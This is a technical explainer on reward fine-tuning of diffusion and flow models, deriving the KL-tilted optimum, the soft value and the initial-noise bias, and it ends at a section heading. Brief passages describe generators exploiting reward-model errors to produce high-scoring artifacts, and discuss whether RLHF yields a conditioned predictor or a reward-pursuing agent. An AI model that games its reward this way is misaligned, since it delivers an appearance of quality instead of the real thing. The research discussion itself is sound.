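# When reward fine-tuning of diffusion and flow models amounts to conditioning the pretrained distribution

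## Reward fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Diffusion and flow models are generative models, which learn from a large collection of examples, such as captioned photographs, and produce new examples of the same kind. Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, as are some tools that predict molecular structures. A pretrained model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, written p_base. Reward fine-tuning trains the model further to shift it toward outputs that score higher on a numerical measure of quality, called the reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from p_base, because a model trained only to increase reward tends to lose the variety it learned in pretraining.

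With the penalty, the best possible tuned model in theory samples from p_base reweighted by the exponentiated reward. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. Whether fine-tuning reaches this distribution in practice depends on how the model generates samples.

### From noise to sample

A diffusion or flow model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. Let time t run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished sample). In the simplest version, training takes a real example X_1 and a draw of Gaussian noise X_0 and blends them:

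X_t = (1 − t) X_0 + t X_1

At t = 0.1 the blend looks like static, and at t = 0.9 like a slightly grainy photograph. As t increases, the blend moves at the constant velocity X_1 − X_0. The network learns to predict this velocity from only the blend and the time. Many pairs of noise and photograph could have produced the same blend, so the best prediction, v(x, t), is the average velocity over all of them. Diffusion models usually predict the noise instead, under a different blending schedule, but *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas that convert one prediction into the other.

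To generate a picture, the sampler draws fresh noise X_0 and follows the velocity:

dX_t = v(X_t, t) dt

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE). If v is exact, the points X_t have the same distribution as the training blends at every time t, so the finished sample X_1 has the data distribution. All the randomness comes from the starting noise.

Other samplers inject new noise along the way. They need a correction, which uses the score ∇ log p_t(x), the direction in which the density p_t of the blends rises fastest. The score follows from v by a simple formula. The sampler then obeys a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

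dX_t = [v(X_t, t) + ½ σ(t)² ∇ log p_t(X_t)] dt + σ(t) dB_t

Here B_t is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding small independent random steps, and σ(t) is the noise level, which the user may choose freely. The injected noise spreads the points out, and the score term moves them back toward denser regions at a rate that exactly cancels this spreading. The distribution at each time is therefore the same for every choice of σ, and setting σ = 0 reduces the equation to the ODE.

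The ODE and SDE samplers differ in how the final sample X_1 depends on the starting point X_0. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian numbers and the blending schedule keeps the variance at 1 throughout. The velocity is then zero everywhere, so the ODE leaves each point where it began and X_1 = X_0. With a constant noise level of σ = 3, the SDE also produces standard Gaussian numbers at every time, but the correlation between X_0 and X_1 is exp(−4.5), about 0.01. Whole paths often matter in reward fine-tuning, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) warns against swapping the ODE and the SDE in such cases, calling them "two different machines that produce the same snapshots".

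### The objective and its optimum

A reward model is a function r(x) that assigns a number to each finished sample. For text-to-image models, it may measure how well a picture matches its caption, or it may be a network trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. Such networks score some pictures wrongly, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that training can exploit these errors, so that the generator produces pictures full of artifacts that score well.

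Maximizing only the average reward is unsafe even when the reward is perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this point for language models, where the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Better exploration does not help, because the collapse comes from the objective itself. Few users want an image generator that can draw only one picture of a zebra, even if that picture is the best one.

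The usual remedy uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

KL(p || q) = E_p[log(p(x) / q(x))]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric: KL(p || q) is infinite if p gives probability to something that q rules out, while p may ignore parts of q at a finite cost. Reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty maximizes

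J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − α KL(p || p_base)

where the temperature α > 0 sets the price of departing from the base model. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, describe this as the most common formulation of the problem.

Its solution takes a few lines. Define the tilted distribution

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z, with Z = E_base[exp(r(x)/α)]

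where Z, which must be finite, makes the probabilities sum to one. Now measure how far any candidate p lies from p*:

KL(p || p*) = E_p[log p(x) − log p_base(x) − r(x)/α + log Z]

= KL(p || p_base) − E_p[r(x)]/α + log Z

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

J(p) = α log Z − α KL(p || p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p = p*, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer. Lu gives this proof, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) contains the same argument for diffusion models with α set to 1. The identity also shows that the objective for any other p is below its maximum by exactly α KL(p || p*), in units of reward.

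Suppose a model has three possible outputs with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 0 and 1, and let α = 0.5. The third output gets a weight of exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39 and the others a weight of 1, so the unnormalized values are 0.5, 0.3 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 2.28, gives about 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. The third output's probability more than triples. The first two become less likely, but their odds stay at 5:3 because their rewards are equal.

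| Distribution over the three outputs | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Third output only: 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Second output lost: 0.35, 0, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Tilted distribution: 0.22, 0.13, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

A model that collapses entirely onto the best output scores no higher on the fine-tuning objective than the pretrained model. The model in the third row has the same average reward as the tilted distribution but assigns zero probability to one output, and the reward curve would not reveal this loss. Checking whether fine-tuning has reached p* therefore requires examining the distribution as well as the reward.

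The odds between any two outputs x and y follow a general rule:

p*(x) / p*(y) = [p_base(x) / p_base(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/α)

Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving α. At α = 0.1, the third output in the example has 99.98 percent of the probability, and the other two still split the rest 5:3.

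### The reward as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The tilted distribution has this form, with p_base as the prior and exp(r(x)/α) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues make the analogy exact by introducing a yes-or-no variable O, which stands for "this output is optimal", and setting

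P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/α)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must be zero or negative. If the reward has an upper limit, subtracting that limit meets this condition and leaves p* unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives P(x | O = 1) = p*(x).

In the three-output example, the shifted rewards are −1, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of passing are 0.135, 0.135 and 1. If we draw outputs from the base model and keep each with its probability of passing, we keep about 31 percent of the draws. Among those, the three outputs appear in the proportions 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. A perfectly fine-tuned model would produce outputs in these proportions directly, without discarding any draws.

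Ordinary conditional generation is a special case. If r(x) is the log-probability that a picture x would be labeled "cat", and α = 1, then p* is exactly the base model's distribution given that label, as Lu points out. With α = 0.5 the likelihood is squared, which is equivalent to conditioning on two independent "cat" labels. If the reward is instead 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a cat by exp(1/α). Other pictures therefore keep some probability at any positive temperature α, and the result approaches strict conditioning only as α goes to zero. Most reward models do not output log-probabilities, so their scores count as "evidence" only by definition, and the size of the update depends on the scale of the scores.

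A random draw from the base model passes the gate with probability P(O = 1) = Z, computed with the shifted rewards. Since the objective J satisfies J(p)/α = log Z − KL(p || p*), J(p)/α is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence O = 1, and raising it brings p closer to the posterior p*. This procedure is called variational inference. The idea of inferring good decisions by conditioning on a good outcome is older than reward fine-tuning and is known as control as inference.

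Korbak and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that choosing the target distribution p* and approximating it are separate problems. Fine-tuning can fail because a bad reward model defines the wrong p*, however good the training, or because a bad algorithm fails to approximate the right one. The Bayesian view describes the target distribution but little of how the model changes during training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet explain why, in experiments on language models, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model over the course of training.

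### Why alignment researchers care

If fine-tuning is conditioning, then facts about the base model carry over to the tuned one in a predictable way. For any property f of a sample, such as whether it contains a watermark,

E_p*[f(x)] = E_base[f(x) exp(r(x)/α)] / Z

Before tuning the model, a developer could estimate how often the tuned version will produce watermarks by drawing samples from the base model and weighting each by its exponentiated reward. When α is small, a few samples carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate becomes unreliable. Anything with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tuning.

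Some safety arguments about language models rely on this view of fine-tuning as conditioning. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text and propose to get useful work from it by conditioning it on carefully chosen observations. Prompting is the simplest way to do so, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of reward fine-tuning that turned text predictors into chatbots, might be another. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictor under some condition rather than an agent that pursues reward. The distinction matters for safety because one can try to choose a safe condition for a predictor, but changing the condition may not change an agent's goals. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. Training might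 turn the model's mechanisms for predicting goal-directed people into mechanisms for pursuing goals, or a complicated condition might be harder for a network to encode than a simple agent that works out what earns reward.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty would be an effective safeguard if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. That seems somewhat too strong, because the theorem is about output probabilities, and two networks with identical outputs on every training prompt can compute them differently and behave differently on new prompts. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) says that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit, but treats it as a further, stronger claim that models trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. He still counts the prior as an advantage, since no one can be sure of having the right reward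 function, and staying close to a distribution learned from human text limits the damage a wrong one can do.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. They are unsure how complete this account is.

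### What the identity leaves open

The derivation above compares distributions of finished samples and allows p to be any distribution. A language model fits this setting fairly well, since it can compute the probability of any text it generates, but a diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability of a finished picture. Passaro and colleagues explain that practical methods therefore penalize changes in the velocity v along the sampling path. With suitable weights over time, this penalty equals the path KL, the divergence between the distributions of whole sampling trajectories. The path KL is never smaller than the endpoint KL, the divergence between the distributions of finished samples that appears in J, and it can be positive even when the distribution of finished samples has not changed.

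Whether a particular method samples from p* depends on whether its optimum, once it penalizes paths, still has p* as its distribution of finished samples, and on how close a real training run gets to that optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed that the optimum of the path objective is in general not p* if the starting noise keeps its original distribution and still influences the finished sample. How close training gets depends largely on estimation, because an exact sampler for p* needs the soft value, a measure of how promising a half-denoised picture is, at every step, and training can only approximate it.

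## Theory: the optimal sampler and the soft value

Filtering the base model's outputs, as in the three-output example, produces samples from p* but can be very wasteful. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) gives the average number of base-model draws per accepted sample as the largest value of exp(r(x)/α) divided by Z. This number can reach the millions when good outputs are rare and α is small, and it is infinite when the reward has no upper limit.

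The alternative is to change the denoising steps so that each run produces a sample from p*. This requires the soft value of each partially denoised state.

### The soft value

The soft value of a state x at time t is

V_t(x) = α log E_base[exp(r(X_1)/α) | X_t = x]

The expectation is over all the ways the unmodified base sampler might finish from x. At t = 1 the sample is complete, so V_1(x) = r(x).

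Suppose the base model, with output probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, first draws starting state A or B with equal probability and then produces an output in a single random step. As before, only the third output has a reward of 1, and α = 0.5.

| Start | First output | Second output | Third output | Expected reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

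From B, the average of exp(r/α) is 0.6 + 0.4 × 7.39 ≈ 3.56, so the soft value is 0.5 log 3.56 ≈ 0.63. The soft value is higher than the expected reward because the exponential gives extra weight to good outcomes. When α is large, the soft value is close to the expected reward plus its variance divided by 2α. As α goes to zero, the soft value approaches the highest reachable reward, which is 1 from B and 0 from A.

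We use the soft value V to adjust each step, multiplying the base probability of moving from x to y by exp(V(y)/α) / exp(V(x)/α), where each V is taken at the time of its state. From B, the probability of the third output rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 7.39/3.56 ≈ 0.83. The probabilities from A don't change, because every output reachable from A has the same reward. We also multiply each starting probability by exp(V/α)/Z, so A falls to 0.22 and B rises to 0.78. The third output then has probability 0.78 × 0.83 ≈ 0.65, and the first two have 0.22 and 0.13, matching p*.

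Lu proves that this works for any number of steps. Along a path, each intermediate factor exp(V/α) appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel, leaving exp(r(X_1)/α)/Z, the factor by which p* differs from p_base. This construction is called the Doob h-transform, with h = exp(V/α). *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) cites Dai Pra (1991) for its use in steering a random process toward a target distribution.

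### The optimal extra drift

In a continuous sampler, the change of probabilities becomes an extra push. Write b(x, t) for the whole drift of the base SDE, including the score term. Over a short time δ, the base sampler moves from x to a Gaussian point y with mean x + b(x, t)δ and variance σ(t)²δ. The h-transform multiplies the density of y by h(y), up to a constant. Over such a short distance log h is nearly a straight line:

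log h(y) ≈ log h(x) + (y − x) · ∇log h(x)

Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean by the variance times the slope and leaves its variance alone. The mean therefore moves by σ(t)²δ ∇log h(x), and the tuned sampler obeys

dX_t = [b(X_t, t) + u*(X_t, t)] dt + σ(t) dB_t, with u*(x, t) = σ(t)² ∇V_t(x)/α

The extra drift u is called the control. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) derives the same result in continuous time, with only the drift changed and the noise left as it was. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also base their fine-tuning theory on this formula in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*.

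The control is proportional to σ², so it vanishes for the ODE sampler, which has no random steps whose probabilities could change. Uehara and colleagues therefore say that their method does not suit models that sample only by an ODE. But one can still find the control for a noisy sampler and then convert the result to an ODE. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) shows that the conversion adds ½σ² ∇log h to the velocity, and that the ODE then samples from p* if X_0 and X_1 are independent under the noisy base sampler.

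The soft value also depends on σ, because base samplers with different noise levels can finish differently from the same half-denoised state.

### Why the reward gradient alone fails

The score of the tilted distribution is ∇log p_base(x) + ∇r(x)/α. Uehara and colleagues warn against applying this formula at every step by adding ∇r(X_t)/α to the drift instead of using the soft value, because the gradient of the soft value equals ∇r only at t = 1. Early in the process, X_t is mostly noise, and a reward model trained on photographs gives no useful signal on such inputs.

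The shortcut fails even when the reward makes sense everywhere. In the earlier example with standard Gaussian data, a schedule that keeps the variance at 1, and a constant noise level σ = 3, the base sampler is dX_t = −4.5 X_t dt + 3 dB_t. Let r(x) = x and α = 1, so that p* is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. The base drift pulls every point toward zero, so a displacement made at time t shrinks by the factor ρ_t = exp(−4.5(1 − t)) before the end. The soft value is ρ_t x plus a term that does not depend on x, so the optimal control is 9ρ_t, which is close to zero at first and large near the end.

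The reward gradient is 1 at every point and every time. Adding it to the drift produces samples with a mean of 0.22. Multiplying it by σ² first, as the formula for u* might suggest, produces a mean of 1.98, nearly twice the correct shift. Neither version accounts for how much of an early push remains at the end of sampling.

A better shortcut replaces the soft value with the expected final reward, E_base[r(X_1) | X_t = x], and uses its gradient. Uehara and colleagues show that this is exact when the final reward equals a function of the current state plus noise whose distribution is the same from every state. The Gaussian example meets this condition, but the two-state example doesn't, because the final reward is uncertain from B and certain from A. Tang writes that it is unclear in general how good the approximation is.

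### The cost of steering

The optimal sampler also solves a control problem, which is the usual starting point for fine-tuning methods. In this problem, we choose a control u and an initial distribution ν for the tuned model, where ν may differ from the base model's initial noise distribution p_0.

To calculate the path KL between the two samplers, divide the time into short steps of length δ. The KL divergence between two sequences of random steps is the divergence between their starting distributions plus the expected divergence at each step. At one step, both samplers draw from Gaussians with variance σ²δ, and their means differ by uδ. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

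|uδ|² / (2σ²δ) = |u|² δ / (2σ²)

Adding up the steps and letting δ go to zero gives

path KL = KL(ν || p_0) + ½ E_tuned[∫₀¹ |u(X_t, t)|² / σ(t)² dt]

Girsanov's theorem, which gives the relative probability of a path under two different drifts, makes this limit rigorous. Both samplers must have the same noise level σ, or the path KL is infinite. With the penalty weight α, the quantity to maximize is

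E_tuned[r(X_1)] − α KL(ν || p_0) − (α/2) E_tuned[∫₀¹ |u|²/σ² dt]

The factor of one half belongs only to the control term. Equation 5 in the preprint by Uehara and colleagues puts α/2 in front of both terms, although the proof in their appendix uses α for the starting term, as does Tang. With α/2 on the starting term, the best starting distribution would be proportional to p_0 exp(2V_0/α) instead of p_0 exp(V_0/α). In the two-state example, B would have a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.78, and the third output would appear 77 percent of the time instead of 65 percent. The error does not affect their training algorithm, ELEGANT, which weights the start correctly.

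The control problem leads back to the soft value. Let V_t(x) now stand for the most that a sampler at x can still achieve, counting its expected final reward minus the control costs still to come. Over a short time δ, a control u raises this value by δ u · ∇V and costs δ α|u|²/(2σ²). The difference is largest at u = σ²∇V/α, the same control as before. Putting this choice back into the problem gives a differential equation for V, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

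∂V/∂t + b · ∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV + (σ²/2α) |∇V|² = 0, with V_1 = r

Here Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. The squared gradient makes the equation hard to solve directly, but the substitution V = α log h removes it and leaves a linear equation for h. The Feynman–Kac formula gives its solution, h_t(x) = E_base[exp(r(X_1)/α) | X_t = x]. The best achievable value is therefore the soft value defined above. It depends only on an average over the base model, so in principle one can estimate it without running the tuned sampler.

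### Path KL and endpoint KL

The objective J in the previous section penalized only the change in finished samples. To see how the two penalties compare, Uehara and colleagues split a path into its endpoint and the route that led there. Let P be the tuned distribution over paths and p its distribution over finished samples. Then

KL(P || P_base) = KL(p || p_base) + E_{x∼p}[KL(P(path | X_1 = x) || P_base(path | X_1 = x))]

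The first term is the endpoint KL. The second measures how much the two samplers differ in the paths they take to the same finished sample. It is never negative, so the path KL is never smaller than the endpoint KL.

The path KL can be far larger than the endpoint KL. Suppose training swapped the roles of A and B, so that each led to the outputs the other used to produce. The three outputs would keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the endpoint KL would be zero. But the path KL would be infinite, because the base model never goes from A to the third output.

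The extra penalty does no harm if the optimizer is free to remove it. The path objective equals J(p) minus α times the route term. The first part is largest at p = p*, and the second is zero when every finished sample has the same distribution of routes as under the base model. One distribution over paths satisfies both:

P*(path) = P_base(path) exp(r(X_1)/α) / Z

This is the distribution that the h-transform produces. Uehara and colleagues point out that the maximization is over all distributions of paths, including those in which the next step depends on the whole history. A sampler that uses only the current state can still reach the optimum, because under P* the next step does not depend on earlier states once the current state is given.

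In the Gaussian example, which can be checked exactly, the optimal sampler's starting distribution has a mean of 0.011 instead of 0. The other samplers in the table keep the original starting distribution.

| Sampler | Average reward | Endpoint KL | Path KL | Reward minus path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward gradient added to the drift | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
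| Reward gradient times σ² | 1.98 | 1.96 | 4.50 | −2.52 |
| Optimal control and start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Of the three modified samplers, only the optimal one has equal path and endpoint KL. The sampler that uses σ² times the reward gradient has the highest average reward, but it does worse on the full objective than no tuning.

### What the optimum preserves

Uehara and colleagues derive two further properties of the optimal sampler. The first concerns the half-denoised states. At every time t, their distribution under the optimal sampler is

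p*_t(x) = p_t(x) exp(V_t(x)/α) / Z

where p_t is the base distribution at that time. The constant Z is the same throughout. At t = 1 the formula gives p*, and at t = 0 it gives the optimal starting distribution.

The second property, "bridge preservation", is that the optimal sampler has the same bridges as the base model. A bridge is the distribution of paths given where they end. In the two-state example, 80 percent of the base model's paths to the first output start from A. Optimal tuning makes this output less than half as common, but 80 percent of the paths to it still start from A.

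For a diffusion model whose sampler exactly reverses the process that adds noise to data, a bridge is that noising process applied to a finished sample. Optimal tuning therefore changes only the distribution of finished samples, not the noising process. As Lu shows, adding noise to samples from p* gives exactly the distributions p*_t above. In theory, the tuned model is the one that pretraining would have produced on a dataset reweighted by exp(r/α).

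Even when the bridges are preserved, where a given starting point leads can change a great deal. B used to produce the third output 40 percent of the time and now does so 83 percent of the time. Reusing an old random seed may therefore not reproduce the old picture, even with a perfectly tuned model. The bridges also do not restrict how often each picture appears, so a model could preserve every bridge and still produce almost only one kind of picture.

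Uehara and colleagues say that the property helps to keep samples within the support of the data, the region to which the base model gives positive probability. This protection seems to come from the form of p*, which is zero wherever the base model's probability is zero, rather than from the bridges, which determine only how the sampler reaches an endpoint. The protection is also limited, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise usually gives every point some positive density, and a high enough reward can make a very unlikely point common.

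### Conditions and rigorous proofs

Uehara and colleagues write p_data for the output distribution of the base sampler, as if pretraining had captured the data perfectly. The derivation holds without this assumption, but p* is then a tilted version of the base sampler's distribution rather than of the data. That distribution includes the sampler's mistakes, and mistakes that score well become more common.

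Being free to choose the starting distribution is a stronger requirement. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that standard control problems and many fine-tuning methods do not optimize this distribution. For example, *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (2026) uses the path penalty but keeps the original noise. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) says that KL-penalized methods, including the reinforcement-learning method DPOK, target the same tilted distribution over paths. This is true only if the starting distribution can change or the starting point has no influence on the finished sample. If the starting point has no influence, V_0 is constant and the original noise is already optimal.

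The penalty must also have the same weight at every step. If the weight varies, the weighted sum is no longer α times the path KL, and the argument for p* does not apply.

Tang gives a careful proof of the continuous-time results. Tang assumes that the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has a smooth solution that grows at most polynomially, and that the resulting control is regular enough for Girsanov's theorem to apply. Tang cites other work for conditions that guarantee such a solution.

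Training never finds the exact optimum, so Tang also bounds the damage from an inexact one. Let η² be the largest mean squared error of the learned control at any time, averaged over the states that the optimal sampler visits. For any event, such as "the picture contains a dog", the probability under the learned sampler differs from its probability under p* by at most

(η/2) √(∫₀¹ dt/σ(t)²) + √(½ KL between the learned and optimal starting distributions)

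With σ = 3, a perfect start and η = 0.6, the difference is at most 0.1. But image models have many coordinates, and η combines the errors in all of them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images with 16,384 coordinates, so a typical error of 0.05 in each gives η = 6.4. The bound is then above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The result shows that small enough errors have little effect, but it is unlikely to give a useful bound for a real image model.

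*Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) proves that exactly one optimal control exists if the KL penalty is large enough. The control is the tuned score, and the sampler takes a finite number of steps, as real samplers do. The proof assumes that the reward and the pretrained score are smooth, meaning that neither they nor their gradients change too abruptly. The optimal control is then smooth too. The penalty makes each step's objective curve downward as the control moves away from the pretrained score. When this curvature outweighs any upward curvature in the next step's value, the objective has a single peak.

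They also give an algorithm that finds the optimum by working backward from the last step and repeatedly refining the control at each step. Each round of refinement shrinks the error by a constant factor, apart from errors passed back from later steps, which shrink at the same rate. This guarantee assumes a known reward and exact averages over the noise. It also requires a penalty that can grow quickly toward the noisy end, because the bounds on the value function multiply from step to step. The theorem therefore applies better to cautious fine-tuning than to fine-tuning that pushes strongly toward reward.

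The unique optimum of Han and colleagues is in general not p*. Their control can only shift the mean of each Gaussian step, whereas the exact h-transform of a step of finite length can also change its shape. The error from this restriction disappears as the steps get shorter. They also keep the starting noise at its original distribution, which causes an error that shorter steps do not remove.

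## Theory: how the starting noise biases the result

Most fine-tuning methods draw the starting noise X_0 from the same Gaussian distribution before and after training, but the sampler that reaches p* draws it from a different distribution. In the two-state example, that sampler starts from B 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the base model. A method that keeps the original noise distribution cannot make this change, so its optimum is generally not p*. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias, or initial-value bias for short.

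### A separate tilt for each starting point

When X_0 keeps its distribution p_0, the starting term of the path KL is zero. The objective is then an average over starting points:

E_{x_0∼p_0}[ E_tuned[r(X_1) | X_0 = x_0] − α KL(P(path | x_0) || P_base(path | x_0)) ]

The control u* = σ²∇V/α is optimal for every starting point at once, so each term reaches its own maximum. The argument that led to p* now applies to each starting point separately and gives

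p_tuned(x_1 | x_0) = p_base(x_1 | x_0) exp(r(x_1)/α) / exp(V_0(x_0)/α)

By the definition of the soft value, the denominator makes the probabilities from x_0 sum to one. Multiplying by p_0(x_0), which training leaves alone, gives the joint distribution of start and finish:

p_tuned(x_0, x_1) = p_base(x_0, x_1) exp(r(x_1)/α) / exp(V_0(x_0)/α)

The tilted distribution would require the same normalizer Z for every start. Here each start has its own. Summing over x_0 gives the distribution of finished samples:

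p_tuned(x_1) = p_base(x_1) exp(r(x_1)/α) · E_base[exp(−V_0(X_0)/α) | X_1 = x_1]

If X_0 and X_1 are independent, the last factor is the constant 1/Z and the result is p*. Otherwise, the factor usually varies with x_1. It is small for outputs that tend to come from promising starting points, so those outputs are less common than under p*.

In the two-state example, training with fixed starts leaves the outputs from A unchanged and raises the third output's probability from B to 0.83, as in the optimal sampler. But half of all runs still start from A, which never leads to the third output.

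| Distribution | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fixed-start optimum | 0.428 | 0.156 | 0.416 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

The odds between the first two outputs, which have equal rewards, are also wrong. They are 2.7 to 1 instead of 5 to 3 (about 1.7 to 1). The second output comes mostly from B, where it loses probability to the third, while the first comes mostly from A, where nothing changes. Tuning therefore raises the first output's odds over the second for a reason unrelated to reward.

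*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the penalty in the control problem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues as an entropic Schrödinger-bridge cost. This is the smallest path KL with which a sampler can turn the original noise into a given distribution p of finished samples. It equals the endpoint KL only if following the base model's bridges back from p leads to the original noise distribution. From p*, they lead to p_0 exp(V_0/α)/Z. Unless V_0 is constant, the penalty for p* therefore exceeds its endpoint KL, which biases the optimum away from p* toward a distribution with a smaller penalty.

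### A Gaussian example

Let X_0 and X_1 be standard normal under the base model, with correlation ρ, and let α = 1. Given X_0 = x_0, the base model draws X_1 from a normal distribution with mean ρx_0 and variance 1 − ρ².

Suppose the reward is r(x) = cx. Tilting by a linear reward only shifts a normal distribution's mean, here by c times the variance, so the tilted distribution has mean c. Fixed-start training instead tilts each conditional distribution, whose variance is only 1 − ρ². The mean from x_0 rises from ρx_0 to ρx_0 + c(1 − ρ²), and averaging over x_0 gives

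mean = c(1 − ρ²), variance = 1

With c = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the mean is 0.38 instead of 2. With ρ = 1, it is 0.

The size of the shortfall follows from the path KL. Moving the mean to m gives an endpoint KL of m²/2. If the starting noise keeps its distribution, the smallest path KL for this shift is m²/(2(1 − ρ²)), which is 5.3 times as large at ρ = 0.9. Maximizing cm minus this path KL gives m = c(1 − ρ²) again.

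Now let r(x) = −x²/2, which favors values near zero. The tilted distribution has variance 0.5. For a fixed x_0, the tilted density is proportional to

exp(−(x − ρx_0)² / (2(1 − ρ²)) − x²/2)

This is a normal density with mean ρx_0/(2 − ρ²) and variance (1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²). The total variance is the variance from each start plus the variance of the means across starts:

(1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²) + ρ²/(2 − ρ²)²

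At ρ² = 0.5, the variance is 0.333 + 0.222 ≈ 0.556. At ρ² = 0.9, it is 0.091 + 0.744 = 0.835, most of which comes from differences between starting points.

The correlation ρ depends on how much noise the sampler injects. If the blending schedule keeps the variance at 1 and the noise level σ is constant, then ρ² = exp(−σ²).

| Noise level σ | ρ² | Mean for r = 2x (correct: 2) | Variance for r = −x²/2 (correct: 0.5) |
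|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.556 |
| 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.732 |
| 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.835 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At σ = 3, the final sample is almost independent of the starting point, so the bias is negligible. At σ = 0.32, the mean moves only a tenth of the way to its target.

### The closed-form theorem

*Are we really tilting?*, by Dandapanthula and Boffi, contains a theorem for any Gaussian base distribution and the reward r(x) = −|x − a|², which is highest at a target point a. The theorem applies separately along each principal axis of the base distribution. Let s² be the base variance along one axis, ρ the correlation between the starting noise and the final sample along that axis, and k = 2s²/α the strength of the reward.

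| | Fixed-start optimum | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the way the mean moves toward a | k(1 − ρ²) / (1 + k(1 − ρ²)) | k / (1 + k) |
| Variance | s² (1 + k(1 − ρ²)²) / (1 + k(1 − ρ²))² | s² / (1 + k) |

Whenever ρ² is above zero, the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large. Setting s² = 1, α = 2 and a = 0 gives k = 1 and reproduces the variances of 0.556 and 0.835.

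With this reward, the gap narrows as the reward gets stronger. At ρ² = 0.9 and k = 9, the mean moves 47 percent of the way to the target instead of 90 percent. At k = 99, it moves 91 percent of the way instead of 99 percent. The linear reward has no target, and its shift falls short by the same fraction, ρ², however strong the reward is.

The theorem also gives the correlation for any noise schedule:

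ρ² = exp(−∫₀¹ σ(t)²/s_t² dt)

where s_t² is the variance of X_t along the axis. For the simple blend (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1 and a constant noise level, this works out to exp(−πσ²/(2s)). At σ = 1, ρ² is almost zero for an axis with standard deviation 0.1, about 0.21 for a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.85 for a standard deviation of 10. The same sampler can therefore forget its starting point along some axes and remember it along others. The bias is worst where the base model's outputs vary most.

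The theorem states these formulas for a guided ODE, but the proof derives them for the SDE with the full control, which is the optimum of fixed-start fine-tuning. The ODE and SDE give different results when X_0 and X_1 are correlated. In the example with r(x) = cx, converting the tuned SDE to an ODE by adding ½σ²∇log h to the velocity moves the mean by c(1 − ρ) instead of c(1 − ρ²). With c = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the mean is 0.2 instead of 0.38. A developer who fine-tunes with a noisy sampler and then generates pictures with an ODE may therefore see even less of the intended change.

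### Too little change, usually

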